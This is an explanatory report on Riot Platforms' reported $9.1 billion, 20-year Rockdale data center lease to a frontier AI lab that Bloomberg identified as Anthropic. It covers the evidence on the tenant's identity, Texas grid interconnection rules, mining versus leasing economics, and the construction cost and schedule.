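# Anthropic's reported $9 billion data center lease with the bitcoin miner Riot

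## What Riot announced and who says the tenant is Anthropic

Riot Platforms is an American bitcoin mining company that has begun to build and lease out data centers. On 10 August 2026 it announced a 20-year lease at its campus in Rockdale, in central Texas, to a tenant it called only a "leading frontier AI lab", a company that trains the most capable AI models. The same day Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the tenant was Anthropic. Riot expects the lease to bring in about $9.1 billion.

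Bitcoin miners run specialised computers to earn newly issued bitcoin, and electricity is their main running cost. Riot mines in Texas and Kentucky. According to The Paypers (2026), it was once Bioptix, a company focused on diagnostic machinery for the biotech industry. Mining still supplied $113.7 million of Riot's $174.2 million revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but each bitcoin cost $90,631 to produce, including wear on the machines, and brought in $71,667. Riot has been selling bitcoin to pay for data centers. According to *Riot Jumps 20% on Anthropic AI Deal as Bitcoin Sales Surge 56%* (The Energy Mag, 2026), it sold about 3.7 times as much bitcoin as it mined in the second quarter, which cut its holdings by 27%, to 11,380 bitcoin. Its first data center tenant, the chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), signed a lease at Rockdale in January 2026.

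Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. It needs data centers to train new models and run existing ones for customers, and in 2026 it has contracted for capacity with several suppliers. The largest earlier deal The Paypers lists is a May agreement to buy close to $45 billion of computing from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### Riot's release and earnings call

Riot Platforms (2026) disclosed the lease in its second-quarter results release. The lease covers 191 megawatts of critical IT capacity, the power available to the computers themselves. The initial term is 20 years, ending in June 2048, and Riot expects about $9.1 billion in contract revenue over that period from a base rent that rises every year. The tenant has two options to extend the lease by five years each, and if it uses both, total revenue would be about $16.1 billion.

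Riot, a listed company, told its shareholders as a fact that it has signed a lease for 191 megawatts. The $9.1 billion is a forecast, and Riot gives the usual legal warning that actual results may differ materially because of risks such as construction delays, supply problems, financing and changes in leasing arrangements. The $16.1 billion is even less certain, since it depends on choices the tenant will not have to make for many years. Some of the press coverage treated these figures as money that Anthropic had already agreed to pay.

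The earnings call began at 4:30 p.m. in New York. Riot Platforms (2026) put up two speakers, its chief executive, Jason Les, and its chief financial officer, Jason Chung, and seven analysts from banks and brokerages asked questions. Nobody on the call named the tenant. Les and Chung did let out several facts about it, however:

- Riot had "contracted directly" with the AI lab, so no cloud company stands between landlord and user.
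- Riot is building to the tenant's own design specifications, a type of project known as build-to-suit.
- The general contractor, Yates Construction, had already worked on projects for the same tenant.
- Riot and the tenant were still arranging an investment-grade credit backstop, a promise by a financially strong company to cover the lease payments if the tenant does not pay.

The backstop is the most useful of the four for identifying the tenant. Google and Meta both train frontier models, but lenders would accept a lease from either company without a guarantor. A frontier lab that needs one is more likely to be an independent company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, though the backstop doesn't indicate which.

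Les also said Riot had signed a non-binding letter of intent with a single tenant, again unnamed, for all of its other large Texas site, at Corsicana. A much larger lease for that site followed in November.

### Bloomberg's report and the companies' replies

Riot announced the lease without naming the lab, and Bloomberg then identified it as Anthropic, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Signs $9.1 Billion, 20-Year Compute Deal With Riot Platforms* (2026). By 10:22 p.m. in New York that evening, the cryptocurrency news site The Block was citing Bloomberg's story in *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026).

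The Paypers reported that Riot declined to comment on the tenant's identity and that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. The Block also asked Riot to confirm Bloomberg's story but had received no answer when it published. These responses are weak evidence for or against Bloomberg's story. If the lease requires confidentiality, Riot would have declined to comment whether or not Bloomberg had named the right tenant.

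The tenant's name is the only important part of the story that comes from unnamed sources. Outlook Business attributed the 191 megawatts, the 20-year term and the "leading frontier AI" customer to Riot, and Anthropic's involvement to Bloomberg. Many other outlets put "Anthropic signs" in the headline and "reportedly" only in the text. Their stories rely on the same Bloomberg report, so they don't add independent evidence that Anthropic is the tenant.

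Later documents from Riot's side have not settled who the tenant is. The Energy Mag's *Riot Platforms Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026), an account of Riot's second-quarter report, uses the same phrase, "leading frontier AI lab", and gives no name. Foley & Lardner, the law firm that represented Riot on the lease, advertised its work in *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* without naming the other party. Basis Desk's *Riot Signs $28B AI Lease for Corsicana Campus* (2026), a short AI-written brief on Riot's November lease of Corsicana, does not identify the tenant there or return to the question of who leased Rockdale.

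Even so, Bloomberg is probably right. It cited more than one person, it made a specific claim that either company could easily have denied, and Anthropic fits what Les and Chung said about the tenant. The report is well sourced, but this evidence doesn't confirm that Anthropic is the tenant.

### The share price

Riot's shares closed down 5.46% on Monday, before the news, then rose 25.26% in after-hours trading to about $24.30, according to The Block. Based on the roughly 375 million shares outstanding in early August, the rise added about $1.8 billion to the company's market value.

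The shares had lost part of the gain by morning. At 9:05 a.m. in New York on Tuesday 11 August, before the market opened, Moadel (2026) reported in *Riot Platforms Soars 17% on $9.1B Anthropic Data Center Deal* that the shares were up 17%. Prior (2026) gave the same percentage for Tuesday morning, and a price of $22.64, in *Riot Platforms (NASDAQ: RIOT) Surges On $9.1B Anthropic Data Center Lease*. The Energy Mag reported a 20% rise for the day. Shares in other companies with AI data center businesses, including IREN, Applied Digital and TeraWulf, also rose.

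It is hard to say how much of this was due to Anthropic's name, because within a few hours investors had learned of the lease, quarterly sales above expectations, the letter of intent for Corsicana and Bloomberg's report.

### A lease, not a cloud contract

Riot signed a data center lease, but much of the coverage described the agreement as a purchase of computing. The Paypers called it a "cloud computing deal". The market news service Newsquawk relayed Bloomberg's story under the headline *Anthropic strikes a USD 9bln deal with cloud computing firm Riot*, and the trade publication w.media ran *Anthropic signs US$ 9.1 billion computing deal with Riot Platforms* (2026).

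In a cloud contract, the customer pays to use computers that someone else owns and runs. Anthropic signed one in April 2026 to run its models on machines from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported that the capacity would include several generations of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors.

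In a data center lease, the landlord provides a building with power and cooling, and the tenant normally fills it with its own chips or a supplier's. Riot calls the Rockdale contract a "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement". Chung said Riot had begun to order transformers, chillers and switchgear (the gear that controls and protects electrical circuits) for the project. He did not mention servers or AI chips.

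Some reports that used the word "cloud" also indicated that the deal was a lease. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $9.1bn, 20-year cloud deal with bitcoin miner Riot Platforms* opens by describing Riot as a miner recasting itself as a landlord for AI. Newsquawk added beneath its headline that deals between AI developers and former bitcoin miners have typically been hosting or lease agreements.

Mislabeling the Riot deal makes it look like a fifth as much computing as the $45 billion xAI agreement, when only the xAI price includes the use of working machines. Whoever equips the Rockdale building will have to pay for the chips on top of the $9.1 billion, and the chips in an AI data center typically cost more than the building.

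The length of the contract also makes little sense for a purchase of computing, because chips age fast. Riot writes off its own mining computers over three years, and a customer committed to one set of AI processors until 2048 would be paying for obsolete hardware for most of that time. Land, a grid connection and a building stay useful for far longer, and the tenant can replace the machines inside several times.

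### What a megawatt means in this deal

Data center companies measure capacity in megawatts of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a building can run. They use two measures. Critical IT capacity counts only the power that reaches the computers. Utility power is the total a site may draw from the grid, and it is always larger because it also covers cooling and the energy lost as heat in transformers and other electrical equipment.

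On its August earnings call, Riot Platforms described a plan for its Corsicana site in which 1,000 megawatts of approved utility power could support up to 756 megawatts of critical IT capacity. The other 244 megawatts would have to cover cooling, losses and everything else on the campus. Riot therefore planned on about 1.32 megawatts from the grid for each megawatt of IT capacity.

The two measures are easy to confuse because Les used "one gigawatt", or 1,000 megawatts, for both on the same call. He used it for the utility power at Corsicana and for the critical IT capacity that Riot had leased or hoped soon to lease across both Texas sites. That capacity comes to 997 megawatts: 191 for the AI lab, 50 for AMD and 756 at Corsicana.

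Rockdale's capacity figures also use two different measures. Les gave the site's capacity as 700 megawatts of utility power, while the lease covers 191 megawatts of critical IT capacity. The AI lab will take more than the 27% of the site's power that dividing the two figures suggests, because the cooling and electrical losses for its building also come out of the 700 megawatts.

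## Why a bitcoin miner had power to lease

Riot had 191 megawatts to lease because it already had the right to draw 700 megawatts from the Texas grid at Rockdale. It built up that connection for mining, when miners could get power within months. By 2026, developers of new data centers in Texas could wait years for a connection, and an AI tenant would pay several times what mining earned from the same electricity.

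### From aluminum to bitcoin

Smelting aluminum takes a great deal of electricity. Alcoa ran a smelter near Rockdale from the 1950s until 2008, next to power plants that burned local lignite, a soft brown coal. The last of those plants closed in 2018, but the high-voltage lines stayed. Whinstone, which built and ran bitcoin mines, was mining on leased land there by 2020, and Riot bought Whinstone in 2021.

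Miners could connect to the grid quickly in those years. Agee Springer manages large connections at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator for most of the state. Springer's *Integrating Large Flexible Loads* (2023) says older industrial plants took three years or more to connect, while the new wave of miners and data centers took months. Before 2022, a large user dealt with its local utility, and nobody coordinated the requests across the whole grid.

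Riot expanded the mine to 700 megawatts of utility power. Riot Platforms' *Rockdale* describes seven buildings, some cooled by air and others by immersing the machines in tanks of fluid. A Riot subsidiary, E4A, maintains the site's substations.

Riot rented the land at this site until January 2026, when it bought 200 acres for $96 million with money from bitcoin sales. The AI lab's building will stand on that land. Owning it makes a 20-year lease simpler, because Riot no longer needs a ground lease that lasts longer than its tenant's lease, and it can offer lenders both the land and the building as collateral.

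By then Riot no longer regarded mining as its main purpose. In late 2025 Josh Kane, its head of investor relations, told analysts that mining was "a means to an end", according to ForkLog's *Riot Describes Bitcoin Mining as a Means to an End* (2025). Riot's goal was to get the most money from each megawatt. In the second quarter of 2026 it wrote off $28 million of unfinished mining works at Rockdale because it had decided to use that capacity for data centers. The write-off involved no new spending and was less than the average monthly rent Riot expects from the AI lab.

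### How a new user gets connected

For a developer without a connection, the process is long. ERCOT's *Planning Guide Section 9* (2025) sets out how ERCOT handled large requests, generally those of 75 megawatts or more, before it changed the system in 2026:

1. The developer gives the local transmission company, which owns the high-voltage lines, technical data on its equipment, a schedule for raising its demand and a formal request for a study.
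2. The transmission company meets ERCOT and any other line owners the project would affect. They agree on what to study.
3. The transmission company simulates the grid with the new load added. It checks whether lines would overload, how much current would flow in a short circuit, and whether voltage and frequency would stay stable after a fault.
4. It identifies the new lines and equipment the project needs, and adjusts the developer's schedule to fit.
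5. The developer signs an interconnection agreement, and the site begins to draw power in stages.

This worked badly once hundreds of developers applied at the same time. The transmission companies studied projects one by one, even though many needed the same spare capacity, and some developers had filed requests for sites they might never build.

Texas lawmakers tried to discourage speculative requests for grid connections. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) required the state's electricity regulator, the Public Utility Commission, to write standards for new or expanded connections at sites with more than 75 megawatts of demand. The developer must pay at least $100,000 for a first study, show that it controls the land, and put up money toward the lines it will need. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop this one.

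ERCOT then moved from studying projects one at a time to studying them in groups. The PUC approved the rules for the first group, Batch Zero, on 18 June 2026 (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections*, 2026). Developers were eager to join because ERCOT will divide the grid's current capacity among the projects in Batch Zero, while later projects may wait years for new lines (Webb, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*, 2026).

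Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon (2026), in *ERCOT Approves Implementing New "Batch Zero Process" for Large Load Interconnections*, describe how ERCOT sorts large users:

- **Base Load** covers sites that already draw power and projects that have finished their studies. ERCOT includes their demand in its model as background and does not study them again.
- **Studied Load** covers projects far enough along to join the batch. ERCOT works out how much power it can reliably supply to each one, which for many will be well below what they want. A project may draw more if it lets ERCOT cut its consumption when the grid is strained, and it may also bring its own generators.
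- Projects that qualify for neither group must wait for a later study.

ERCOT's deadline for the Batch Zero results is 9 April 2027, and developers then have 30 days to sign an interconnection agreement. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT expects to open applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027 and publish the final transmission plan that fall.

Governor Greg Abbott (2026) added another obstacle on 3 August, a week before Riot announced its lease, when he ordered ERCOT and the PUC to audit every data center in the interconnection process before letting any more of them advance. The auditors must ask each project about its power supply, water use, tax breaks, owners and effects on neighbors, and refuse a connection to any that does not comply. At the time, ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times its grid's record demand, and about 90% of them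 came from data centers.

The order slows the queue, though the law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) points out that it is not a moratorium. ERCOT planned to pause the Batch Zero studies during the audit, which it expected to take several months but less than nine. As of mid-August, ERCOT had not asked to move the April 2027 deadline but had warned that it might.

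### Is Rockdale exempt?

An analyst on Riot Platforms' August earnings call asked whether the company was involved in the batch process. Les replied that Rockdale and Corsicana "are not subject to the batch process" because years-old interconnection agreements cover their power.

Les is right about the power Rockdale already uses. According to Wilson and colleagues, a site that first drew power before 10 July 2026 counts as Base Load and needs no further study and has no new obligations under the batch rules. ERCOT includes such sites in the Batch Zero model, but they don't have to compete for capacity. The SB 6 connection standards apply only to new or expanded connections. Abbott's audit covers data centers still going through the interconnection process, and Riot is not asking for more power for this lease. Riot would probably lose these advantages for any power above 700 megawatts, and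 Les said it was pursuing more than that.

The exemption also depends on how Riot connects the new building. In its 2025 guide, ERCOT required a new study if an existing site raised its peak demand by 75 megawatts or more, or if a large user moved or added a connection point to a different part of the network on a different circuit.

The first condition limits how Riot can use the site. At the ratio Riot plans for Corsicana, 191 megawatts of critical IT capacity would need about 253 megawatts of utility power. To supply that without raising the site's peak, Riot would have to shut down mining machines. The 50 megawatts leased to AMD would take perhaps another 66 megawatts, leaving roughly 380 megawatts for mining. Les said Riot would keep mining with the remaining capacity until it found tenants.

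The second condition is harder to check. Les told another analyst that the AI building needs new high-voltage equipment and that Riot had already secured the transformers. Riot avoids a new study if it attaches them to its existing connection, but it may have to join the queue if it needs a feed from a different circuit. Les said the project would use "in-place power capacity under our active interconnection", which suggests that Riot plans to use the existing connection.

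Replacing miners with AI computers does not by itself require a new connection study under the 2025 guide, but Riot may still have to report the change. Transmission companies use computer models of how each large site responds to a disturbance on the grid, and AI servers respond differently from mining machines. Texas RE's *MOD-032*, guidance from the region's grid reliability monitor, notes that large customers must report changes to those models through their utility. If the equipment differs substantially from what the transmission company first studied, ERCOT's guide allows for a new stability study. This study would be narrower than a new application, but it could still lead to changes to the building's electrical design.

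Separate rules cover what large computing sites must do during brief grid disturbances. If hundreds of megawatts of computers switch to backup power at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and a small fault can become a larger one. In July 2026 the PUC approved rules that forbid covered sites from disconnecting while voltage and frequency stay within set ranges, according to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026). Some older sites are exempt, but ERCOT may ask them to cut their consumption at times if they can't meet the standard. PUC analyst Floyd Walker wrote that the risk grows with each new large computing site, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. Riot would be wise to build to the new standard even if Rockdale qualifies as an older site, since requests to cut power would cost an AI lab much more than they cost a miner.

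SB 6 also leaves unclear whether utilities must be able to cut off the AI building in a grid emergency. The requirement applies to large customers whose load was "interconnected after December 31, 2025". The building will first draw power in late 2027, but through a connection that is several years older, and the wording does not settle which date counts.

Les's claim holds if the AI building takes over power that miners now use and gets it through the same connection. In that case, the delays facing everyone else make Rockdale more valuable, as Les argued when he called Abbott's letter a positive development for Riot.

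### What a megawatt earns from mining

Riot Platforms published enough detail on the second quarter of 2026 to show why the 1,587 bitcoin it mined cost more, on average, than they were worth:

| Per bitcoin, second quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Electricity | $46,313 |
| Staff, repairs, insurance, ground rent and other direct costs | $9,934 |
| Less credits for switching off | −$6,335 |
| **Cost without depreciation** | **$49,912** |
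| Depreciation of mining machines | $40,719 |
| **Cost with depreciation** | **$90,631** |
| Value of the bitcoin when mined | $71,667 |

Riot therefore took in about $21,800 more per coin than it spent to run the machines, but $19,000 less than the full cost. It makes sense to keep existing machines running, because switching them off would not recover what Riot paid for them, but buying new ones is much harder to justify. On Riot's schedule, it will have written off about 85% of the remaining value of its current machines by June 2028, when it expects to complete the AI building.

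The third quarter was a little better. Daodu (2026), in *Riot Platforms Sold 79% of Its Bitcoin Last Quarter*, reports that the full cost of mining a coin was $78,805, while the coin was worth $70,855. Daodu also reports a $37.7 million mining loss for the quarter. That loss must include other costs, because the shortfall per coin accounts for only about $13 million of it.

Comparing mining with the lease requires figures per megawatt. Mining machines make guesses, called hashes, at a number that earns the next bitcoin reward. At the end of June, Riot's machines could make 44.4 exahashes, or 44.4 billion billion guesses, per second. They averaged 87% of capacity over the quarter, or about 38.6 exahashes per second.

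Riot paid $63.4 million for power in the quarter after credits, at a net 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it used about 1.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Over the quarter's 2,184 hours, that averages 807 megawatts across its sites in Texas and Kentucky. That puts the fleet's efficiency at about 21 joules per trillion hashes, including cooling, and its draw with every machine running at about 930 megawatts. Mining revenue of $113.7 million a quarter comes to roughly $490,000 a year for each of those 930 megawatts.

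Riot expects the AI lease to bring in an average of about $457 million a year, or about $1.8 million per megawatt based on the estimate of 253 megawatts of utility power.

| Per megawatt of utility power, per year | Mining | AI lease |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $490,000 | $1.8 million |
| Left after running costs | $150,000 | $1.4–1.6 million |
| Left after depreciation | −$130,000 | $1.0–1.2 million |

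The last row spreads the cost of the AI building, which Riot puts at $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion, evenly over 20 years. It leaves out interest, which will be large because the building is financed mostly with debt. The lease figures also average 20 years of rising rent, so the gap will be smaller at first. Even so, the lease has a large advantage. For mining to earn as much as the lease after running costs, a bitcoin would have had to be worth about $270,000, nearly four times its value in the second quarter. In practice the price would have to be even higher, because a higher price attracts more miners, and each machine then earns fewer coins.

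The revenue comparison understates the lease's advantage if the tenant pays for electricity on top of the rent. A miner pays for its own power, which made up 82% of Riot's running costs before depreciation and credits. Riot expects operating costs to take only 10% to 20% of the AI lease's revenue, or $46 million to $91 million a year. If the building ran at full power and Riot paid the 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour that its mining power cost before credits, electricity would use up all of that, leaving nothing for staff, maintenance, insurance or property tax. Riot's estimate therefore suggests that the tenant will pay for its own power, as tenants in large data centers usually do.

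### Paid to switch off

Riot earns the credits in its mining costs because bitcoin miners, unusually, can stop at almost any time and lose only the coins they would have earned while their machines were off. ERCOT must constantly balance supply and demand, and it pays some large customers to use less electricity when power is short. Riot buys electricity at fixed prices under long-term contracts, so it can also gain by giving up power it has already bought when the market price rises.

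Mining brought in about 6.5 cents for every kilowatt-hour Riot used in the second quarter, so the company was better off turning off its machines whenever it could get more than roughly that for not using the power. The credits came to about $21 million in the first quarter and $10.1 million in the second. They vary with the weather and the state of the grid, which makes them a less reliable source of income than rent.

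An AI lab has much less reason to switch off than a miner. The rent alone is about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour the building could use, and the lab must also pay for chips and probably electricity. It would sign such a lease only if it expected the computing to be worth more than these costs combined. Switching off can also interrupt a long training run or cut off paying customers.

Riot Platforms' *Grid Support*, a page promoting mining as a service to the grid, makes the same contrast, describing miners as able to adjust their power use easily, "unlike traditional data centers". It also quotes ERCOT's chief operating officer, Woody Rickerson, who said the grid operator could use demand as easily as generation to keep the grid in balance. Riot is now replacing some of the flexible demand it promoted with data center demand, which it described as less flexible.

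On a very hot afternoon, a mine might shut down and leave its 253 megawatts for other customers, while an AI building of the same size would probably keep running. ERCOT would then need that much more generation when power is scarcest, even though Riot has not asked to raise Rockdale's 700-megawatt connection limit. The amount is only about 0.3% of the grid's record demand, but it will matter more if many Texas miners make the same switch, as Riot plans to do at Corsicana.

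SB 6 lets ERCOT regain some of this flexibility in an emergency by having large customers with substantial backup generators either run them or cut their demand. But this authority comes from the standards for new and expanded connections, so if Rockdale is exempt from those standards, ERCOT may not be able to use it there.

Other electricity customers might benefit from the change. Texas divides the cost of its transmission lines among users according to their demand at the grid's peak in each of four summer months. A miner that shuts down then avoids most of the charge and leaves others to pay it, while an AI data center that keeps running pays a full share. SB 6 requires the PUC to review this method, so the benefit may change before the data center opens.

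### Effects on the town

Riot's strongest argument that it benefits the local area is about jobs and taxes. Pierre Rochard, then its vice president of research, told a Texas Senate hearing in 2023 that mining companies were the top employers in Rockdale and the largest taxpayers to its school district, according to Blockworks' *Riot Platforms Pushing Back Against 'Misguided' Texas Mining Bill*. Rochard was arguing against a bill that would have restricted miners, and he also credited tax abatements with attracting them to Texas. A company can be a district's largest taxpayer and still pay much less than it would without an abatement. The AI building will cost more than $2 billion and could add far more to the tax base than the mine did, but the town's revenue from it will depend on any tax breaks Riot gets.

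Les said Riot's sites already follow the water practices Abbott wants from new data centers, including closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and bringing their own supply. He also said Riot supports paying for its own infrastructure and transmission upgrades. He made these general statements on a call with investors and gave no figures for how much water Rockdale uses now or will use once the AI building opens.

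The site could become quieter or louder. Air-cooled mines run many fans, so closing part of the mine may reduce noise. But the new building will have its own chillers, which will run nearly all the time, whereas a mine goes quiet when power is expensive.

Any effect on electricity bills would reach well beyond Rockdale, because a large user can raise prices across the ERCOT market. The mine already uses a lot of power, so most of the added pressure on prices would come during the expensive hours when miners used to switch off.

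Abbott's audit would produce better evidence on several of these points, since it collects information on projected water use, cooling methods, tax breaks and steps to limit noise. But it covers projects seeking a connection, so if Riot is right that Rockdale is exempt, the audit may never require the company to provide that information about the AI building. The PUC's separate survey of data centers' water and power use could supply some of it, though Abbott ordered the audit partly because some data centers had failed to comply with that survey.

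## What Riot has to build, and by when

Riot has to finish the first half of a new data center at Rockdale by December 2027 and the rest by June 2028, at an estimated cost of $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion. When it announced the lease in August 2026, it had a final design, cleared land and a contractor, and had begun ordering equipment. Until then, it had delivered only 25 megawatts of data center capacity, for AMD, at about a third of the new project's estimated cost per megawatt.

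### Why a mining hall is not enough

A bitcoin mine can be a simple building. Interruptions cost its owner little, so the owner has little reason to pay for backup generators, batteries or spare cooling equipment, all of which an AI lab with paying customers will want.

AI computers are also harder to cool. A single rack of recent AI processors can draw 100 kilowatts or more, as much as 20 or 30 mining machines. Fans can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so the newest systems pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. Some of Rockdale's mining halls already use liquid cooling, but they immerse whole machines in tanks instead.

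Riot Platforms describes the new building as a "Tier 3 data center". The term comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that rates data centers on four levels. Its third level requires a building to be "concurrently maintainable", which means that staff can take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service for planned work while the computers keep running. In practice, the owner needs:

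- **Spare equipment.** If a hall needs ten chillers on the hottest day, it must have at least eleven.
- **A second path for power and cooling.** Staff can then shut off a cable, switchboard or pipe and supply the hall another way.
- **Generators on site.** Uptime treats these as the dependable source of power and the grid as a cheaper alternative. Batteries keep the computers running while the generators start.

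A Tier 3 building can still lose power after an unexpected failure, particularly if staff are working on the other power path at the time. Uptime's Tier 4 standard adds protection against this.

Developers often apply "Tier 3" to buildings that Uptime has never certified, so the label doesn't show how much backup power the AI lab will get. Backing up the whole building would take about 250 megawatts of generators, or more than 80 of the three-megawatt diesel units common at large sites. The lab might accept less backup power for training than for serving customers, because it can resume an interrupted training run from a saved copy.

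### From the grid to the rack

Electricity passes through several sets of equipment on its way to the computers, and Riot has to install all of them:

1. **High-voltage transformers** at a substation take power from the transmission lines at more than 100,000 volts and reduce it to tens of thousands. Riot said in August that it had secured these transformers. E4A, the subsidiary that maintains Rockdale's existing substations, is helping to develop the new one.
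2. **Medium-voltage switchgear** divides the supply among the parts of the building and disconnects a faulty circuit before it affects the others.
3. **Smaller transformers and low-voltage switchgear** bring the power down to a few hundred volts and send it to the halls. Power distribution units then split it among the rows of racks.
4. **Chillers, pumps and pipes** carry away the heat, since almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. Riot had begun to order the chillers by August.
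5. **The computer halls** hold the racks. Yates Construction, the general contractor, is responsible for putting up the building and coordinating the trades that fit it out.

Engineers then test the whole system, a stage called commissioning. They run it with dummy electrical loads in place of computers and switch off equipment to check that the backup takes over. This work comes last, so one late transformer or switchboard can delay a hall that is otherwise finished. Riot is therefore using its interim loan from Morgan Stanley to order first the equipment that takes longest to arrive.

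Riot makes some of this equipment itself. Its subsidiary ESS Metron, bought in December 2021, manufactures low- and medium-voltage switchgear and power distribution units. On the August call, Riot's finance chief, Jason Chung, described these as among the most severely constrained components in the data center supply chain.

Owning the factory lets Riot put its own orders first, but the factory is busy. In mid-2026 Riot's engineering business, ESS Metron and E4A, had $177.1 million of unfilled orders, nearly five quarters of work at its pace then. About 90% of them were for data centers. Riot had increased its manufacturing capacity by 25% during the year and was reserving some of it for its own projects. The engineering business's revenue then rose from $37.3 million in the second quarter to $47 million in the third, according to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre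 Contracts Reach $38B* (2026).

Chung said owning ESS Metron has saved Riot $23.8 million since 2021, about 1% of the cost of the AI building. Control over delivery dates is worth more to Riot, because a few weeks' delay in the whole project could lose it as much in rent. ESS Metron doesn't make the high-voltage transformers or chillers, so owning it doesn't give Riot control over when those arrive.

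### What the $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion covers

Riot Platforms expects to spend $11 million to $12 million per megawatt of critical IT capacity. Chief executive Jason Les told an analyst that the company based this range on the finished design, the prices of the equipment it had begun to buy, and information from Yates about the cost and availability of labor. He said it included "a healthy contingency reserve". But Riot also calls the figure "illustrative", which suggests that a contract has not fixed the price.

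The estimate almost certainly leaves out the chips. Les explained it entirely in terms of design, building equipment and labor, and AI computers for 191 megawatts would typically cost several times the estimate. Whether it includes the land makes little difference, since the $96 million Riot paid for the land is less than 5% of the estimate.

Riot's other projects show how much the cost per megawatt depends on what the landlord has to provide. In 2025 it planned two core-and-shell buildings at Corsicana, with only the structure and basic services, for $214 million, or about $1.9 million per megawatt, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The lease Riot signed for Corsicana in November 2026 is for powered land, where the landlord normally supplies the site and its electricity and the tenant builds the data center. Construction for that project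 costs about $6 million per megawatt, according to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), an AI-assisted summary in Chinese of Riot's third-quarter results.

| Project | Cost per critical IT megawatt | What Riot provides |
|---|---|---|
| Corsicana, 2025 plan | $1.9 million | Core and shell |
| AMD at Rockdale | $3.4 million | Data center, apart from equipment AMD pays for |
| Corsicana, November 2026 lease | $6 million | Powered land |
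| AI lab at Rockdale | $11–12 million | Complete Tier 3 data center |

The gap in spending per megawatt between the two Rockdale projects is smaller than it looks. Riot also buys and installs equipment specific to AMD, and AMD reimburses Riot for it, plus a margin. Riot books these payments as "tenant fit-out" revenue, which came to $50.5 million in the first half of 2026. If all of that equipment went into AMD's first 25 megawatts, it added about $2 million per megawatt to the $3.6 million Riot spent on that stage. The total would still be about half of what Riot expects to spend per megawatt on the AI lab's building, which suggests that AMD's is much simpler.

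If the AI building cost 10% more than planned, the extra $210 million to $230 million would exceed Riot's budget for all 50 megawatts of AMD's capacity.

### What the AMD project proves

AMD signed its lease in January 2026, initially for 25 megawatts. Riot Platforms (2026) told investors on its first-quarter call that it had delivered the first 5 megawatts on schedule in January. It delivered the other 20 in May, also on time, and kept to its $90 million budget.

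This is a good record, though a short one. Riot couldn't have built 5 megawatts of data center from nothing in a few weeks, so it must have done much of the work before AMD signed or adapted an existing building. For the AI lab, Riot is starting with bare ground. It also has to spend much faster, at about $100 million a month, to get through $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion in the 22 months between the announcement and completion. Riot spent at most $18 million a month on AMD's first stage, assuming the whole budget was spent between January and May.

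AMD's second 25 megawatts are a closer comparison, because Riot is building most of that capacity after the tenant committed to it. AMD ordered the expansion in April 2026, and Riot promised to deliver 10 megawatts in November 2026 and the other 15 in May 2027. MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists an expected cost of $83.2 million, which Riot had lowered to $81 million by August. Riot scheduled 13 months for 25 megawatts of the simpler design, and now plans to complete 96 megawatts of a more complex one in 16 months.

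The AI lab's schedule could still be realistic despite the slower pace of the AMD expansion. AMD may not have wanted its capacity sooner, and Yates can put far more people on a $2 billion project than on an $81 million one. Riot had also been working on the AI lab's design for months before it announced the lease. But the AMD project gives little evidence of whether Riot can manage a building this size, so the schedule depends heavily on Yates's experience with the same tenant.

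The AMD lease also brings in less. Riot expects an average of $63.6 million a year from all 50 megawatts, or about $1.3 million per megawatt of critical IT capacity, compared with about $2.4 million from the AI lab. One would expect a higher rent for a building that costs more than three times as much.

AMD also has an option to lease another 50 megawatts at the site, on terms similar to those for its existing capacity. It can lease a further 100 only if it takes the 50 first. Les said that restrictions on the second option preserve Riot's flexibility. If AMD used both options, it would have 200 megawatts, and the two tenants would have 391 between them. That would require about 517 megawatts of utility power at the ratio Riot planned for Corsicana. Rockdale's 700-megawatt connection could supply that and leave about 180 megawatts for mining.

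### The schedule

Riot also has to build a much larger project at Corsicana alongside Rockdale. The lease signed in November commits Riot to deliver 910 megawatts there in three phases, the first due three months before the AI lab's first phase at Rockdale. 品傳媒 reports that the same AI lab is the tenant at both sites.

| Due date | Site | Critical IT megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Rockdale (AMD) | 10 |
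| May 2027 | Rockdale (AMD) | 15 |
| September 2027 | Corsicana | 400 |
| **December 2027** | **Rockdale (AI lab)** | **96** |
| January 2028 | Corsicana | 200 |
| **June 2028** | **Rockdale (AI lab)** | **95** |
| July 2028 | Corsicana | 310 |

Riot therefore has to deliver 1,101 megawatts for AI lab leases between September 2027 and July 2028, 44 times what it had delivered to AMD by August 2026. Powered land takes less work per megawatt than a finished data center, but 品傳媒 puts Corsicana's construction cost at about $5.5 billion, more than twice that of the Rockdale building. Both projects need transformers, switchgear and electricians in the same part of Texas at the same time. Riot set the Rockdale dates in August, when it still had only a letter of intent for Corsicana.

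Riot has already moved one completion date at Corsicana. In late 2025 it expected to finish two core-and-shell buildings there, with room for 112 megawatts, in the first quarter of 2027. It then replaced them with a single 168-megawatt building for denser computing, at the same cost, and MarketBeat gives the new target as the second quarter. The change was probably worthwhile, since Riot gained 50% more capacity for a delay of only about three months. The same delay at Rockdale, however, would push the first phase into March 2028.

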